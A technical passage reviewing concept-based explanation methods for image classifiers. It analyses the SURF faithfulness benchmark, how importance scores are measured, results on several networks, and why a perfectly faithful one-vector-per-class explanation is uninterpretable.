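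Even from one number, a perfect map is possible. The perfect explanation's score for class $k$ is $u_k = (w_k \cdot a)/\lVert w_k \rVert$. If the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent, as about a hundred vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost certainly are, some vector $z$ satisfies $w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert$ for every class at once. A map that outputs $u_k z$ then gives

$$w_k \cdot (u_k z) = u_k \lVert w_k \rVert = w_k \cdot a,$$

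which is the network's own score without the constant. The definition of completeness uses the best possible map, so the perfect explanation's completeness is 1, and training simply failed to find a map that achieves it.

The earlier version of the experiment supports this. Kumar and colleagues gave a similar map the scores for all classes and positions at once. With a perfect explanation, the map agreed with the network on 95.8% of images and had a probability error of 0.067. The loss function also matters. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the one-number map to match the class scores directly, agreement was about 6% for both perfect and random concepts.

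The check also leaves out random vectors with importances fitted to the network, which would be a harder case for SURF. For example, if a class has weights (3, 1) and the arbitrary vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), importances of 2.25 and 1.25 reproduce the weights exactly, since 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1). SURF's errors are then zero. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, an exact fit would require many random vectors, which is a good reason to run SURF with only a few concepts.

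### Seven methods on one network

Kumar and Ahuja then fitted seven methods to the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class, and tested them on new images. The last row repeats the fully random explanation for comparison, but that explanation had only one concept per class.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
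| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all have a higher score error than the random explanation. This overstates the problem for ICE and CRAFT, whose surrogates usually still predict the right class. Their main error is in how far that class scores above the others, as in the 101-class example above.

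Kumar and Ahuja suggest that one cause is the use of class-specific concepts. SURF computes the "piano" score of every image, including images of crabs and chairs, from the piano concepts. ICE and CRAFT fit those concepts only to images of pianos, while the sparse autoencoder learned from images of all classes. Kumar and Ahuja also point out that most of the methods never try to match the class scores. ConceptSHAP aims for accuracy, while ICE, MCD and HU-MCD match the scores only with a leftover term that a reader cannot interpret.

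### Importances in the wrong units

The importance scores are a less obvious cause. SURF multiplies each coefficient by its importance, which makes sense only if the importance measures class score per unit of concept. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja used the dot product of the class's weights and the concept's basis vector, which measures this. They used TCAV for ICE, the Sobol index for CRAFT and the Shapley value for ConceptSHAP. These three measures rank concepts and were not designed as multipliers.

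The mismatch can be severe for ICE. Just before a linear layer, the derivative along a concept vector is $w_k \cdot v_j$ for every image, so the standard TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A concept with a coefficient of 4 and a dot product of 2 adds 8 to the class score, but SURF would count it as 4. A concept that lowers the class score would count as zero. ICE can also use the dot products to split a class score into contributions, so the benchmark tests a weaker explanation than ICE can give.

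Kumar and colleagues measured how much the importances matter by keeping each method's vectors and fitting new importances to minimise the score error. They used 49 concepts per class and a ResNet-50 without its averaging step, so that the last layer has separate weights for each of the 49 grid positions. They then also fitted how much each concept counts at each position. The table shows the probability errors, and the last row is a method that fits the vectors too.

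| Vectors from | Original importances | Fitted importances | Fitted importances and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.120 | 0.534 | 0.203 |
| PCA | 0.879 | 0.216 | 0.055 |
| NMF | 0.933 | 0.303 | 0.097 |
| ICE | 0.977 | 0.308 | 0.121 |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 | 0.203 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.870 | 0.631 | 0.426 |
| CDISCO | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.886 |
| Fitted to the class scores | – | 0.123 | 0.023 |

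Replacing only the importance scores removed about two thirds of ICE's error and almost half of CRAFT's. Much of the error SURF measures in these methods therefore comes from the importance scores rather than the concepts. Fitting the positions helped every method, but most modern networks average over the grid before the last layer, leaving no positions to fit.

K-means is the closest of the tested methods to ACE's clustering. With every importance set to 1, it has the lowest probability error of any method before refitting, but a score error of 106.8. Its scores are so large that softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class. The network is often almost certain as well, so the probability error is small whenever k-means's top class matches the network's, which it did for 90% of images. SURF needs both errors because the probability error alone would miss how far the scores are from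 the network's.

### What the autoencoder had to work with

The sparse autoencoder's lead could be due to having more concepts available for each image. According to the appendix, Kumar and Ahuja gave it 505 features, or five for each of the 101 classes, and allowed five to be active at a time. ICE and CRAFT have the same total, but the autoencoder's features are shared across classes, so it can use any five of the 505 for a given image, while ICE always uses the same five concepts to explain the piano score.

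Sharing concepts between classes also increases the number of importances. With one for each pair of feature and class, the autoencoder has 505 × 101 = 51,005, compared with 505 for ICE. Kumar and Ahuja do not say which importances they used for the autoencoder. If they used dot products with the class's weights, as for MCD, the autoencoder also avoided the problem with units. Its low error may come from shared concepts, sparse coefficients or better importances, and the benchmark does not separate their effects.

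ConceptSHAP was at a disadvantage in several ways. Yeh and colleagues optimise its vectors so that a trained map can recover the prediction, but SURF removes that map. ConceptSHAP also finds concepts shared across classes, so Kumar and Ahuja fitted 100 concepts and kept the five with the largest Shapley values for each class. They chose 100 to limit the computation needed for the Shapley values, and expect that more concepts would improve faithfulness. They used a third party's implementation, adding the missing map and correcting the completeness score.

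Its error of 0.882 is therefore weak evidence against using the prediction to find concepts. With 49 concepts per class, ConceptSHAP's vectors were still worse than those of every other method except CDISCO after the importances were refitted. But with a single concept per class on an ordinary ResNet-50, Kumar and colleagues measured an error of 0.683 for ConceptSHAP after refitting, and at least 0.823 for the other existing methods.

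### Other networks and more concepts

The ranking of the methods varies with the network and the measure. On VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, Kumar and Ahuja found a lower probability error for the autoencoder (0.567) than for ICE (0.616), but ICE agreed with the network's predicted class on far more images (93.7% compared with 62.4%). On Inception-V3, the autoencoder had a lower error than MCD (0.226 compared with 0.327), but MCD matched the predicted class more often (89.1% compared with 72.0%).

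Kumar and Ahuja also tested a MobileNetV2 that predicts which of a list of attributes are present in a photograph of a face. The surrogate was right for 96.6% of attributes with MCD, 81.9% with the autoencoder and 76.1% with ICE. With ConceptSHAP and CDISCO it was right for about 51%, no better than chance.

CRAFT was right in only 19.6% of cases. One possible reason is that its coefficients and Sobol indices are never negative, so its surrogate can only add evidence for an attribute. If most faces lack most of the attributes, a surrogate that consistently predicts "present" would do worse than chance. However, ICE did much better even though its coefficients and TCAV scores are also never negative.

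In the third task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages. Transformers have negative activations, which rules out ICE and CRAFT, and MCD and ConceptSHAP did not suit the task either. The autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Kumar and Ahuja report that the network's own estimates are wrong by 5.14 years on average.

On the Caltech-101 task, adding concepts reliably made explanations more faithful only for MCD and HU-MCD, whose errors fell steadily and then levelled off. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The importances may again be the cause, since each new concept with a wrong multiplier adds its own error to the sum.

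Kumar and Ahuja propose choosing the number of concepts by finding the point where the error levels off. Researchers now choose this number largely by habit, using 10 in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja cite research on working memory suggesting that people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Their rule cannot be used for a method whose error never levels off.

### What the benchmark leaves out

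Kumar and Ahuja did not test ACE, FACE or the methods of Doumanoglou and colleagues, although they list ACE's deletion test among the existing measures. CRAFT's result is a poor guide to FACE's, because FACE also ranks concepts by Sobol indices and would have the same problem with units. A fair test would use the dot products as importances for both methods and show whether FACE's penalty brings the class scores closer to the network's, including on images from other classes, which FACE never uses in fitting.

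SURF covers only a network's final linear layer, not the encoder that produces the activations. The final layer is the easiest part of a network to explain, because the effect of any direction on a class score is its dot product with the class's weights. CRAFT's sub-concepts and the concepts ACE found in Inception-V3 come from earlier layers. The part of the network after those layers is nonlinear, so no fixed set of importances could reproduce it exactly. Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to such layers for future work. They also say researchers should report SURF together with evidence that people understand the concepts.

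### One vector per class

The perfect explanation in the random-concept check shows why that second kind of evidence matters. Its only concept for class $k$ is the direction of the class's weights, $v_k = w_k/\lVert w_k \rVert$, with importance $\lVert w_k \rVert$. The surrogate's score is then

$$\hat{y}_k = b_k + \lVert w_k \rVert \left( \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert} \cdot a \right) = b_k + w_k \cdot a = y_k,$$

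which is the network's own score for every image and every class. No other explanation can have lower errors, and none can use fewer concepts per class. But all it tells a reader is that the network called the picture a zebra because the activation pointed strongly in the "zebra" direction.

This direction would also pass a test of coherence. If the network is accurate, the images that extend furthest along it are nearly all zebras, so people would easily spot an intruder image among them. The explanation fails because its concept is the class itself rather than the stripes, mane and grass the reader wanted.

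An optimiser finds this solution if nothing prevents it. Kumar and colleagues proposed Optimally Faithful (OF), which fits the vectors and importances directly to the network's class scores. With one concept per class, it reached a probability error of 0.005 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.000 on a vision transformer. They explain that OF can recover the classifier's own weight vectors, and they report that it did so perfectly on the transformer.

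The same method also had lower errors than existing methods in two other tests. In the experiment with 49 concepts per class, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja took explanations fitted on Caltech-101 and applied them, without refitting, to small grey pictures of clothing. OF's probability error was 0.070, while the existing methods had errors of at least 0.254 even with fitted importances and positions. When the researchers altered images slightly to make the surrogate disagree with the network as much as possible, OF's error rose to 0.388 and the others' to between 0.627 and 0.982. A close copy of the last layer should do well in both tests, whether or not people can understand its concepts.

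Kumar and colleagues suggest investigating whether OF's faithfulness comes at the cost of interpretability, which they name as an open question. The algebra is already enough to answer this for the case of one vector per class. Faithfulness therefore cannot be the only objective, and a discovery method needs another requirement that keeps its concepts smaller than a class, such as non-negative factorisation, sparsity or the use of image segments. Using fewer shared vectors than there are classes would also rule out the one-vector-per-class solution, but it would not make the remaining vectors interpretable.

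### The methods side by side

The table below shows how each method finds concepts and what is known about how much computation it needs and how well people understand the results. "Matching" refers to the HU-MCD study, in which guessing would be right 20% of the time. A dash means there is no reported figure or user study.

| Method | Unit embedded | What the method optimises | Prediction used in fitting? | Concepts | Trained parts | Reported computing cost | Human evidence |
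|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Stretched segments | Distance to cluster centres | No, only in ranking | Class-specific | TCAV's linear classifiers | About 45 seconds per classifier on Inception-V3, with up to 1,000 per class | 99% on odd one out; 43% on matching |
| ConceptSHAP | Grid positions | Recovery of the correct label, plus a readability term | Yes, through the head | Shared | Vectors and a two-layer map | Much faster than training a network; subsets to score double with each concept | Found all five shapes in synthetic images; none on photographs |
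| ICE | Grid positions | Reconstruction error, non-negative | No | Class-specific | Vectors and coefficients | – | Users favoured NMF over other factorisations |
| CRAFT | Square crops | Reconstruction error, non-negative | No, only in ranking | Class-specific | Vectors and coefficients | – | 61–70% on odd one out; helped users in two of three tasks |
| Sparse autoencoder | Grid positions | Reconstruction error with few active concepts | No | Shared | Encoder and vectors | Works in small batches, on over 60 million vectors for ImageNet | – |
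| MCD | Grid positions | Sparse rebuilding of each activation from others | No | Either | No network; clustering and PCA | Grows with the square of the number of activations | 31% on matching |
| HU-MCD | Masked segments from SAM | As MCD | No | Class-specific | As MCD | – | 70% on matching |
| UIBE and successors | Grid positions | Few active detectors per patch; from 2024, also uncertainty without the concepts | Only from 2024 | Shared | Directions, thresholds and margin | – | – |
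| FACE | Square crops | Reconstruction error plus KL divergence | Yes | Class-specific | Vectors and coefficients | 2.6 seconds per class | – |
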